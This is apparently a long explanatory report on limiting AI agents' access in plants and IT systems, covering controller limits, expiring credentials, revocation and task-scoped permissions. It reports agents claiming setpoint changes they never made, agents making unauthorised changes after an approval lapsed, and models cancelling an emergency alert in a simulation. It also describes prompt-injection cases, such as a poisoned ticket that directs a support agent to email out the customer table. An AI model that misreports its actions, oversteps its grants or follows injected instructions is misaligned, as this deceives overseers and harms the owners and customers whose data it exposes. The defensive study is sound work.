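The limits belong in the controller's program, and the agent must have no permission to change them. If the controller has a key switch, the switch should be in the run position. A separate safety system, which the agent cannot reach, shuts off the steam at 95 °C. If the agent stops responding, the controller returns the setpoint to 80 °C. Operators must be able to override the setpoint at any time, because a limit that locked them out during an emergency would be dangerous.

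### What a bad proposal can still do

The agent can raise the setpoint from 80 °C to 85 °C in five permitted steps, the last 40 minutes after the first. It cannot go above 85 °C, whatever its reason. If the surroundings are at 20 °C and the tank loses heat in proportion to the temperature difference, the loss rises by a factor of 65/60, or about 8%. The increase may affect the product more than the energy bill. If the product degrades twice as fast for every 10 °C rise, it degrades about 41% faster at 85 °C than at 80 °C.

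Frequent changes can also do damage. An agent that switched between 80 °C and 81 °C every ten minutes would make 144 changes a day. The controller would accept all of them, and the steam valve might wear out early. A daily limit on the number of changes would prevent this.

Combinations of settings are harder to limit. If the agent can also slow the flow through the tank, it can keep the product hot for longer, which may spoil it even if temperature and flow are each within their allowed ranges. The controller would need a rule that covers both settings together, and someone has to understand the process well enough to write it.

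A narrower range reduces the possible harm but also the possible benefit. With a range of 79 to 81 °C, the agent could increase the heat loss by less than 2%, but it could not choose 77 °C on a day when that would be better.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes the same limitation in a real machine, which a language model agent operates to coat mirrors with thin layers of material. The control software enforces interlocks on the server, outside the agent. But this safety layer has no model of the coating process and cannot check whether a permitted recipe will produce a good mirror. Several other rules, including limits on how quickly the power may change, exist only as project policy. Nobody has yet tested the safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it.

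Simulating proposed actions before carrying them out can catch bad ones that are within the limits. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a language model proposes an action, a simulation predicts the result, and a validation step accepts or rejects the action. If the model fails to find an acceptable action after a fixed number of attempts, a conservative fallback policy or a human operator takes over. For the heated tank, an accurate simulation could predict the spoiled product that the range check misses.

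### A test on a live plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested agents on a real air-handling plant of the kind that supplies industrial dry rooms. In 14 live runs, an agent tried to bring either the chamber temperature or the dew point, a measure of humidity, into a target band. Every command went through a safety layer, which checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed something. The layer also limited the size of each step and the total change, and imposed a waiting time. The layer then wrote the value, read it back and recorded the command.

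The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. The safety layer refused 25 of their 61 commands: 15 named a setpoint that the run did not allow, 9 exceeded the limit on total change and 1 was too large a step. Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setpoint they could change or what the limits were, so the refusals do not show that the agents were defying instructions. Eleven of the refused commands concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. A competent agent may therefore attempt forbidden changes because they would help with its task.

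The agents' reports were less reliable than their control. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one of these runs, an agent reported five changes during 3 hours and 10 minutes in which it issued no commands, and it claimed to have read back the values for four of them. Twice it noticed that the setpoint had not moved and blamed the plant. In each run, 24% to 68% of the factual claims made by the open-weight model GLM-5.2 were unsupported, compared with 4% to 19% for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Better models may reduce the problem, but even the lower rate is too high for decisions on which lives depend. These errors support the agencies' advice on safety decisions and Joo and Kim's recommendation to treat the safety layer's log, rather than the agent's account, as the record of what happened.

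The test covered one plant and two fairly forgiving tasks. It shows that a checking layer can contain an agent's ordinary errors, but nobody attacked the system, and the agents had no reason to try to bypass the layer.

### What one-way data gives up

With a data diode, an agent cannot adjust anything, so the plant loses some of the benefits of automatic control, which can be valuable. Evonik, a chemical company, credits AI with helping its Oxeno business save energy, and says that running a large chemical plant involves thousands of decisions about things like temperature.

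How much a plant loses with one-way data depends on how quickly the process responds. In Joo and Kim's tests, the dew point took 15 to 21 minutes to enter its band after the first accepted command, and the temperature took about an hour when it reached its band at all. An operator could easily have typed in those changes. Conventional controllers already make the adjustments that have to happen every second. For slow processes, then, the main drawback of one-way data is the staff time it takes, which grows with the number of setpoints. Honeywell promotes its agents partly as an answer to a shortage of experienced operators.

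An owner can recover the benefits by adding a return path that carries only proposals to the checking controller. The link is then no longer physically one-way, and its security depends on the software that receives the proposals. This tradeoff seems reasonable for a dry room, where the worst permitted setting mostly wastes energy or spoils an experiment, but it is hard to justify where a permitted setting could injure someone.

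### Operators who follow bad advice

A read-only agent can still cause a change by persuading an operator to make it. If the agent invents a pressure reading and recommends opening a valve, an operator who follows the recommendation sends a genuine command, and the controller has no basis for rejecting it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually and may miss information that the AI missed. False alarms add to operators' workload and can lead to further mistakes.

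The owner can reduce this risk by applying the same limits to people as to agents. On the mirror-coating machine, an interlock that blocks an action from the operator's panel also blocks the agent's equivalent call. Operators can also compare the agent's advice with readings directly from the control system. The agencies recommend training operators to use other evidence too, such as vibration sensors and their own senses. An operator who must approve dozens of routine proposals a day may stop checking them, so approval works best for the few changes that matter most.

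Silencing an alarm is a command, even though it does not change the state of the equipment, so an advisory agent should not have permission to do it. In one simulated experiment, models cancelled an emergency alert that could have saved a man's life.

### What stolen plant data reveals

A data diode keeps commands out of a plant but does not keep the plant's data secret, since its purpose is to send that data out. An agent with no control over the equipment may still leak information that helps an attacker. According to Dragos, causing physical damage through a safety system requires detailed knowledge of the particular process, including where no other protection exists. Dragos considered this knowledge so hard to obtain that such an attack was more likely to shut down a plant than to cause physical destruction. After the August 2017 attack, the Triton group broke into a file server to learn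 how the plant had responded.

The nine agencies single out network diagrams, equipment inventories, logic diagrams and safety information as more dangerous than other data because they remain useful to attackers for years. Individual temperature and flow readings lose their value faster, but a model trained on them may retain them for longer. Collecting measurements from many sites in one place also makes that place a more attractive target.

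An owner should control what data leaves the plant as carefully as what comes in. An agent that predicts generator failures needs vibration and temperature readings, but not the plant's network diagram or the code in its safety controllers. For some tasks, a server inside the plant can calculate a summary and send only that. Running the model on the owner's computers keeps the data away from an outside provider, but an agent with internet access could still leak it.

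## Access that expires

An agent's permission with no end date stays open until somebody remembers to withdraw it, like the key left in PROGRAM before the Triton attack. Microsoft warns in its advice on identities for agents, "Temporary access that lacks an expiry mechanism becomes permanent access in practice."

A time-limited grant stops working after a set period, called its time to live (TTL), unless somebody renews it. The alternative is standing access, where the agent holds its rights all the time, even when no task is using them.

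### The life of a grant

Vault, a program from the company HashiCorp, can issue database passwords that work for a limited time. Each password comes with a lease, a record of how long it is valid and whether its holder can renew it. Suppose an agent has to read a shop's PostgreSQL database at 2 p.m. to prepare a report. HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets management* and HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* describe the stages its grant would go through:

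1. The agent's host software requests a read-only account on the database.
2. Vault approves the request if it fits a policy that the owner wrote in advance. For a riskier right, the owner could require a person's approval.
3. Vault creates an account with a random password and a lease that ends at 3 p.m.
4. The host software connects with the password, and the agent runs its queries.
5. At 2:50 the host software asks for another hour. Vault counts from the time of the request, so the lease now ends at 3:50 and not at 4:00. Vault may also allow less time than the host software asked for.
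6. At 3:50 the lease expires, and Vault revokes the account.

If the agent finishes at 3:10, the host software can give up the lease then. The owner can also revoke it at any time, or revoke every lease for the database with one command if she suspects a break-in. PostgreSQL checks a password only when a connection opens, so revocation also has to remove the account's rights or close its connections. Otherwise an agent that is already connected could keep using the database.

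Security engineers call this pattern just-in-time access. The system grants rights when a task needs them and withdraws them afterwards. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity the same across tasks and time-limiting its rights. The logs then show one agent with a named owner, and the agent returns to minimal rights when each task ends.

The weak point is often the request for a password. The host software has to prove its identity to Vault with some credential. If that credential never expires and Vault approves every request automatically, a thief who copies it can get a new password at any time.

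### Access tokens and refresh tokens

Gmail and Microsoft 365 use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to her account without sharing her password. *RFC 6749 OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) describes two kinds of token. The application sends an access token with each request for data. When that token expires, the application sends a refresh token to the authorization server, which issues a new access token. The new token's scope can be narrower than the original's but never wider, according to *Refreshing Access Tokens*, a guide for developers.

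A stolen access token stops working when it expires, often within an hour, but a stolen refresh token may let the thief keep obtaining new access tokens until the owner revokes it. The refresh token therefore needs more protection, and the agent has no reason to see it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes token vaults, which keep the credentials and give the agent only a handle, a reference that is useless anywhere else. The agent then cannot leak the credentials, and the owner can end its access by cancelling the handle. A manipulated agent can still do damage through the handle while it is valid.

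### Temporary AWS credentials

AWS issues temporary credentials to programs that take on a role, which is a named set of permissions. The table lists the credentials' current lifetimes and the limits AWS sets on roles.

| How the program gets the credential | Minimum | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes on a role | 15 minutes | 1 hour | The role's own setting, up to 12 hours |
| It uses one role to take on another | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
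| It requests a session with a user's permanent keys | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 36 hours |

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents. It also recommends attaching a session policy, a further limit that the program sets when it requests the credential. The session then has only the permissions that appear in both the role and the session policy. For example, an agent whose role can read and write a storage bucket could, in a single request, get a 15-minute session that can only read it.

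### Macaroons

*AIP* (2026) points out that the holder of an OAuth token cannot narrow its permissions without going back to the authorization server. This is inconvenient for an agent that wants to give a sub-agent a small part of its rights for five minutes. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a token whose holder can add restrictions but cannot remove any.

A macaroon uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can work out the key from the code or produce the code without the key. The service starts with a secret key *K* and a random identifier, and each restriction adds a step:

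*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "time ≤ 15:00")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "operation = read")

The service gives the agent the identifier, the first restriction and *s*₁. The agent can calculate *s*₂ and pass the narrower token to a sub-agent. The sub-agent cannot calculate *s*₁ from *s*₂ to remove the read-only restriction, and the agent cannot calculate *s*₀ from *s*₁ to remove the end time. When a request arrives, the service recalculates the chain from *K* and checks every restriction, using its own clock for the end time.

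In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, an online forum holds a macaroon, valid until 8 May, for a range of stored data. The forum derives a second macaroon from it that lets a single user access one item from one network address until 1 May. The user's macaroon keeps both end times, and all its restrictions must hold, so the earlier end time applies and adding a later one would have no effect.

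Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it, unless a restriction, such as one on network address, prevents this. Only the service can verify it, because doing so requires *K*. *AGENTCAP* (2026) instead uses public-key signatures, which other systems can check without contacting the issuer. Its tokens have an expiry time and a call limit. A token that an agent passes on cannot expire later or allow more calls than the original, and each transfer reduces the number of further transfers allowed.

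A time restriction on a macaroon applies to the whole token, so an agent that needs to read for an hour but write for only five minutes would need two tokens. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate TTL for each right, so that the right to write could expire before the right to read.

### Revoked access that still works

A self-contained token includes its scope, its end time and the issuer's signature. A service can check these without contacting the issuer, which makes requests fast, but the service may miss a revocation. If an agent receives a one-hour token at 2:00 and the agent's owner revokes its access at 2:05, a service that checks only the signature and end time will accept the token until 3:00.

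The service can avoid this by using tokens that are only references and checking each one with the issuer. Revocation then takes effect almost at once, but every request requires a query, and the service depends on the issuer being available. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes short-lived access tokens as another option. It requires authorization servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. An owner who disconnects an agent may therefore stop it from getting new tokens without cancelling the one it is using.

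AWS takes a third approach. Its temporary credentials remain valid until they expire, but AWS checks the permissions behind them at every request. To end a role's sessions early, AWS adds a rule that denies all requests from credentials issued before a set time. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that this time is about 30 seconds in the future, because the rule takes time to reach all of AWS's servers. The rule affects everyone using the role, so stopping one agent can interrupt others that share it. It does not affect sessions that start after the set time, so the owner also has to remove the agent's right to take on the role. Otherwise the agent can get a new credential.

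Lifting such a block too early can also restore the rights of a session that has not yet expired. AWS's *Revoke user access* tells administrators who remove a user to keep the rule that denies access in place for at least 12 hours.

Revoking an agent's credential, even perfectly, does not stop work that the agent has already handed to other systems. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent queues a job and makes a reservation with a provider. The owner then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees that the agent's process has ended. A remote worker can still take the job from the queue and complete the reservation, because that step no longer uses the token.

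Zhu and Wang propose that each provider block effects that depend on the revoked grant at the point where they would take place. In their small test suite, a scheduled action still went ahead in three runs without this block. In two of them the owner only cancelled the task, and in the third the system only stopped issuing new rights. The block stopped the action in all four runs that used it, including one after a restart. The method cannot cover a provider that offers no way to check or stop its pending work. In that case, Zhu and Wang would report the result as indeterminate, which is more useful to an owner than a false assurance that the agent has stopped.

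An approval can also lapse after an agent reads it but before the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models on tasks in which the owner withdrew approval, or a condition for it changed, partway through. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. When the agents received no notice of the withdrawal or changed condition, four of the models each completed the task with an unauthorised change in 25 to 34 of 36 runs. The fifth, Fable, did so in 17 of the 22 runs that its provider did not refuse.

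In many of these runs, the agent could not have known that its approval had ended. When the system notified the agents, GPT made one unauthorised change, and Sonnet and Fable made none. Gemma still made 10, and Qwen made 15, mostly because it sent the change before a notice could arrive. Notices help a capable model follow the rule, but an owner can always withdraw approval just after the model last checked, so the service has to check the approval when it makes the change. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain and OpenHands, two widely used toolkits for building agents, run an approved call without rechecking the approval.

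### When renewal restores standing access

A short TTL limits an agent's access only if renewal can fail. Spring's library for connecting Java programs to Vault renews leases by default just before they expire, until they reach a final limit. In HashiCorp's *Manage dynamic credential leases*, the example lease initially lasts 768 hours, or 32 days. HashiCorp also shows operators how to raise a limit to 120 days. If the host software keeps renewing an agent's one-hour lease for 32 days, the agent has standing access for those 32 days.

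Even with automatic renewal, a thief who copies the password but cannot renew the lease loses access when the lease ends or the owner shuts down the program that renews it. The renewals also leave a record. But automatic renewal does not limit the agent itself, or an attacker who controls the host software.

The issuer can limit the agent by renewing its access only while a separate system, such as the ticket queue that assigned the work, lists the task as open, and only up to a fixed total time. A person could approve any extension beyond that time. The agent should not be able to reopen the ticket. The same limits should apply to refresh tokens, because an hourly access token gives little protection against an agent whose host software can refresh it indefinitely.

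### What a shorter lifetime changes

A shorter lifetime reduces the chance that something hostile happens while a right is live. Suppose hostile events, such as an intruder searching a server for credentials, arrive independently of the agent's work at an average rate λ. If a right is live for a total time *T*, the chance that at least one event finds it live is

*P* = 1 − exp(−λ*T*)

The table uses an illustrative rate of λ = 0.01 per hour, or one event every 100 hours on average. The third column shows how many records an intruder who arrived at the start could delete at ten per second.

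| Time the right is live | Chance that an event finds it live | Most deletions possible |
|---|---|---|
| 32 days | 99.95% | 27,648,000 |
| 8 hours | 7.7% | 288,000 |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 36,000 |
| 1 minute | 0.017% | 600 |

Reducing the lifetime from eight hours to one minute makes it about 460 times less likely that an event will occur while the access right is active. With AWS's minimum of 15 minutes, the chance is 0.25%. Birgisson and colleagues say that macaroons can be valid for just seconds. But the benefit depends on the total time an agent has access, so an agent that receives 60 one-minute grants a day is exposed for as long as one with a single one-hour grant.

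The damage an intruder can do once inside depends on how fast they can act as well as how long they have access. If an intruder can make 600 deletions in a minute, a one-minute grant is enough to delete all the customers of a shop that has 500. The deletion at PocketOS, a software company, took nine seconds. An agent that has access for long enough to do useful work probably also has enough time to do serious harm.

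A right to delete therefore needs limits on rate and amount as well as an end time. With a limit of 20 deletions per grant, an intruder can delete at most 20 records, whether the grant lasts a minute or a day. The call limit in *AGENTCAP*'s tokens and the refund agent's hourly budget work this way. A rate limit, such as one deletion per minute, also gives somebody time to notice and revoke the grant. A short lifetime is still useful because it makes an intruder less likely to get the chance to use the 20 deletions.

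### When the danger arrives with the task

The formula assumes that hostile events are independent of the agent's work. That is reasonable for a thief who finds an old token in a log file, but wrong for prompt injection, because the agent reads the hostile instruction during the task, when its access rights are active.

If an agent reads 200 messages in a task and one message in 10,000 contains a malicious instruction that the agent would follow, the chance that it reads at least one such message is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. The chance is the same for a 20-minute lease as for an eight-hour lease if the agent reads all 200 messages while it can write.

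Expiry is most useful against stolen credentials, forgotten permissions and sessions that nobody closed. It helps less with mistakes made while the agent is working, or with an agent that has an aim of its own, which may be able to wait for a suitable grant or invent a reason to request one. During a task, it matters more which rights the agent holds at the same time. An owner can withhold write access until the agent has finished reading, but an instruction the agent picked up while reading may still be in its context and take effect once it can write. It is safer to do the writing from a fresh session that receives only checked data.

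### What the agent keeps after expiry

When a read grant expires, the agent can no longer use it, but it keeps what it has already read. If the agent opened a customer file at 2:30 and its access ended at 3:00, the file may still be in its context at 3:30. If it then gained the right to send email, it could disclose the file, even though it never held both rights at once.

The information can also outlast the session. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that run for tens of hours. The software resets each session every hour because agents otherwise become less active and get stuck in idle loops. Five minutes before each reset, it prompts the agent to update its memory files, which the next session can read. These files are useful for long tasks, but they would also carry a secret or an injected instruction into the next session.

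A temporary password saved in an agent's memory file becomes useless when its lease ends, but a customer's address saved there remains sensitive. A permanent password that the agent found in an email also keeps working, so the agent can still access whatever that password unlocks after its permission to read the mailbox expires.

To remove what the agent has learned, the owner has to delete its context, its memory files and any copies in caches or other agents. If the agent needs some of that information later, the system must instead keep a record of what the agent has read and restrict its rights based on that record.

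### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, a system that combines expiring rights with such a record. An agent starts with few rights and draws on a budget to borrow more when it needs them. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, had already proposed giving intelligence staff tokens to spend on access to secret documents, with riskier access requiring more tokens.

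The proposal sets three limits. The baseline is the access the agent always has, without using any of its budget. The envelope is the most access it can borrow unless the owner changes the policy. The ceiling forbids certain operations and combinations, whatever the agent's budget. One forbidden combination is having all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

Each borrowed right has a weight *w*, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or permissions). The longest lease is 60/*w* minutes, so an agent can borrow a read right for up to 60 minutes and a write right for up to 20. By the same formula, an administrative right would last less than seven minutes. The agent can return a right early, after which it stops counting against the agent.

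A session keeps its properties until the system discards its context, even if the rights that created them have expired. For example, once an agent has held a right to read private data, its session counts as carrying sensitive data. Sub-agents inherit the session's properties. The fraction φ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination of properties. For the Rule of Two, φ is the number of properties the session carries divided by three.

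| Properties the session carries | φ | Multiplier 1/(1 − φ) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | Not allowed |

The cost per minute of everything the agent has borrowed is

ρ = 1/(1 − φ) × Σ *h w*

Here *h* is a surcharge for repeated requests. It starts at 1, rises with each recent request, and then gradually falls back. Parkinson and colleagues apply the formula to a coding assistant that has to fix a failing build in a public repository. The assistant's baseline includes reading public issues, so its session already contains untrusted input. The charge for borrowing the right to read the code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Writing to a public repository adds an external channel, so the multiplier rises to 3 for both rights.

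Without a surcharge, holding both rights costs 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, or 240 units for 20 minutes. The agent in the example instead reads for six minutes, which costs 9 units, and then borrows the right to write for six minutes. Because this is its second request, *h* is about 1.22 for that right, and the cost is 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units per minute. The total is 93 units.

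Much of that saving comes from returning the rights early. An agent that borrowed both rights at the start and returned them after 12 minutes would use 144 units. Reading first saves the other 51 units and reduces the time with write access from 12 minutes to 6.

The budget in the example holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute. When it reaches zero, the system withdraws every borrowed right. In a second example, an injected instruction makes the agent collect private code and try to publish it. The agent borrows read access to one private repository per minute and gets eight before the next would exceed the remaining budget. The ceiling blocks it from publishing the code. The budget then runs out, and the agent loses all eight rights. When it tries to publish again 15 minutes later, the ceiling still blocks it because the agent has read private data during the session.

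In this example, the ceiling prevented the leak, while the budget limited how much private code the agent could read and for how long. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget limits exposure, not harm. An agent with a full budget could use up to 900 units in an hour, which at a multiplier of 3 would allow up to 100 minutes of write access, spread over two or more repositories. It could do serious damage in far less time, so the ceiling should block irreversible operations, or each use should require approval.

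Nobody has tested the proposal. The figures come from a short simulation with values that Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the model. They do not know whether agents would respond to the costs. An agent might ignore them, or save units by doing the task badly. An attacker could also use an injected instruction to drain the budget and block legitimate work, or to find out from the prices which repositories are sensitive. The sticky properties work only if the system discards the agent's memory when a session ends, so memory files like those in *Is this machine playing?* would stop them from working.

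The sticky ceiling looks more promising than the prices because it does not depend on the agent's cooperation and it accounts for what the agent remembers. An owner could adopt the ceiling without the budget. Some of the other parts already exist. For example, GitHub can issue tokens that expire after one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. Using these tokens for the 20-minute write leases would also require either a way to revoke them early or a proxy.

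### Tasks that outlast their credentials

Expiry can interrupt legitimate work. An agent that uses one AWS role to take on another needs a new credential every hour, and customers cannot raise that limit. Vault revokes a lease when the token that created it expires, even if the lease has time left. HashiCorp's *Troubleshooting Lease Expiration* suggests giving applications tokens with a long maximum lifetime, or tokens whose lifetime closely follows the application's. That suits a web server that runs for months, but it gives an agent standing access.

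Permissions with very short lifetimes can expire before the agent's software uses them. Santos-Grueiro tested single-use permissions with a time limit. When 16 workers shared one client process, almost none of the writes succeeded with a limit of 100 milliseconds, because the client's median delay alone was 342 milliseconds. With a one-second limit, about 99% succeeded when the workers wrote to different records. Giving each worker its own process raised the success rate at 100 milliseconds to about 96%. An owner should therefore measure how long an operation takes under load before choosing how long the permission for it lasts.

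A more serious problem is access that expires halfway through a job. Suppose an agent has to correct 10,000 customer records and its access expires after 6,000. If it starts again from the beginning, it may apply some corrections twice. The owner can have the agent work in batches of 500 and save each batch, along with the batch number, in a single database transaction. The database then undoes any interrupted batch, and the agent can use a new credential to continue after the last complete one. If expiry interrupts a payment, the agent should check whether it went through before trying again.

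Dividing the work also provides natural points for renewal. The issuer can renew access after each batch if the record shows progress and few errors. *AI Identity* notes that agents often act long after the user's last session, so if a person has to approve the renewal, the request must be able to reach her when her browser is closed. If she is asleep, the agent should save its work and wait.

In a plant, stopping may itself be dangerous. The heated tank's controller should treat expiry like a loss of contact with the agent and return the setpoint to 80 °C instead of leaving it at the agent's last setting. Some processes, such as a controlled shutdown, cannot safely stop midway. The agent should start such a process only if its remaining access time covers the whole sequence, or a conventional controller should run the sequence after an operator approves it.

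## Deciding how much access a task needs

Even when an agent's rights have an expiry date, something has to decide which rights it gets for each task. An owner can leave this decision to software that reads the task description, to a person who approves requests, or to the agent itself, which chooses among the tools it already has.

Over-granting gives the agent a right that the task doesn't need, which an attacker can exploit or the agent can misuse by mistake. Under-granting withholds a right that the task needs, so the task fails or somebody has to step in. Both error rates are needed to judge how well access is decided, because a system that grants nothing never over-grants.

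### Software that reads the task

In September 2026, independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan measured both errors in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. The test used 600 office tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task's label lists which of 15 possible permissions the task needs.

Noyan's system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. First, the permission must be within the role ceiling, the set of all permissions that the employee's department may ever use. Second, a classifier, a small language model trained for this one job, must predict from the task description that the task needs the permission. Third, fixed rules forbid certain combinations of permissions. For example, an agent that can read the company database may not also send web requests, except in the data department, whose work requires both.

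Noyan measured exposure by giving each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, then adding up the weights of the permissions an agent holds. Four permissions have a weight of 3, eight have a weight of 2 and three have a weight of 1, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of 31. The table shows the averages for the 100 tasks that Noyan kept back for testing.

| Checks in use | Exposure left | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
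|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |
| Ceiling, classifier and forbidden combinations | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

A department-wide limit on access rules out little because it has to allow every task the department might do. Companies accepted this for human staff because nobody has time to reissue an employee's access rights for each task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can issue matching rights in a fraction of a second.

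The 84.4% figure makes the result look somewhat better than it is, however, because it counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and at least 90% of the permissions granted had to be necessary, averaged over the permission types. No version of the classifier met both.

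Adjusting the classifier mostly trades one error for the other. At the same settings, it over-granted on 23% of tasks and under-granted on 21%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples by Noyan, over-granted on 42% and under-granted on 11%. Noyan prefers the stricter classifier for security because an attacker cannot use a permission that was never granted. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models also made both errors, omitting permissions that the work required and granting unused or sensitive ones. Making such models more cautious would not by itself correct both errors.

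Better-defined permissions may help more than a better classifier. The permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the remaining risk from granting too much access, because it covers both harmless and confidential tables. Noyan suggests splitting this permission by how sensitive the tables are, which a database like PostgreSQL already supports.

The rules against combining certain permissions made no difference in the main test because the classifier never granted a forbidden combination. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. For instance, every department may read uploaded files, so a rule against combining uploads with web requests removed web access from 28 of the data department's 90 tasks, though none of the 28 involved an upload. Noyan proposes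 applying such rules only when an agent tries to use the second permission of a pair, but has not tested this.

### How a poisoned description defeats the classifier

The classifier predicts what access a task description requires, but it cannot identify who wrote the description. Suppose a company creates tasks for its support agent by copying customers' tickets. An attacker submits a ticket that asks for help with a login and says the fix is to export the customer table and email it to a given address. The classifier correctly predicts that this task requires reading the database and sending email outside the company, so it grants both.

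Noyan acknowledges that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the figures don't measure how the system performs under attack. The ceiling and the forbidden combinations would still apply, because neither depends on the description. In this example, a rule against combining the two permissions would stop the export unless the department is exempt.

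Text that the agent reads later in the task cannot expand its permissions, because the classifier has already run. Owners can therefore write the task description from a trusted employee's words alone ("answer this ticket") and let the agent open the ticket only after the system has set the agent's permissions.

### Rules that change during the task

The access a task needs is sometimes clear only after the agent has started. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the agent's rules from the user's request and revise them as the work proceeds. The rules cover each tool's arguments as well as the tool itself, so a rule can allow a message to one recipient and no others. Ordinary code then checks every tool call and blocks any that no rule allows.

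In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived in an email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. Once the agent finds it, the task turns out to be summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes new rules that allow reading email, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. After the agent finds the name, the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but no rule allows sending email, so the attempt to forward it fails.

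An injected instruction might still persuade the model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding. Progent guards against this by treating additions and restrictions differently. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the rules *P* allow, then new rules *P′* are a narrowing when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and an expansion otherwise. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, decides which of the two applies. Progent applies narrowings at once, but an expansion needs approval from a person or from a setting that the owner chose in advance. Without approval, the set of allowed calls can only shrink.

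Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two prompt injection benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, chat and office work, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, so the approval step prevented nothing. Attacks rarely succeeded because the model that wrote the rules seldom proposed what the attacker wanted. The first set of rules, written before the agent had read any outside text, alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the review took fairly little time. The AgentDojo tests also allowed harmless read-only tools throughout,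 so withholding writes until the task called for them provided much of the protection.

Progent does not stop attacks that use only allowed calls, such as a product page that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. It also assumes that the user's request is honest, so, like the classifier, it is vulnerable to a poisoned description. Most of the failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

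*Bounded Agents* (2026) reran Progent on AgentDojo with hand-written rules and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. No attack succeeded, and the agent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks while under attack, about the same as with the paper's own system. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two recent models without any protection resisted AgentDojo's standard attack in 20 banking trials each. A strict list of approved payees therefore had no thefts to prevent, but it reduced task success from 100% to 80% when there was no attack, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. An owner would notice the blocked payment immediately, but would see the list's benefit only when an attack got past the model.

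### A person who approves requests

When software withholds a permission that a task needs, someone has to decide whether to grant it. At Noyan's rate of 23%, a team whose agents carry out 100 tasks a day would face at least 23 such decisions. Many coding agents ask far more often because they request approval for individual commands.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

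Most commands are safe, so such a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment commissioned by Anthropic provides better evidence. The researchers hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

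The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated replacement. But neither point explains why the testers did worse as the session went on. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described the same decline, including clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than growing trust. A tool that widens an agent's rights after repeated approvals could therefore be doing so because the user is tired.

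A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script may show the script's name but not the files it will delete.

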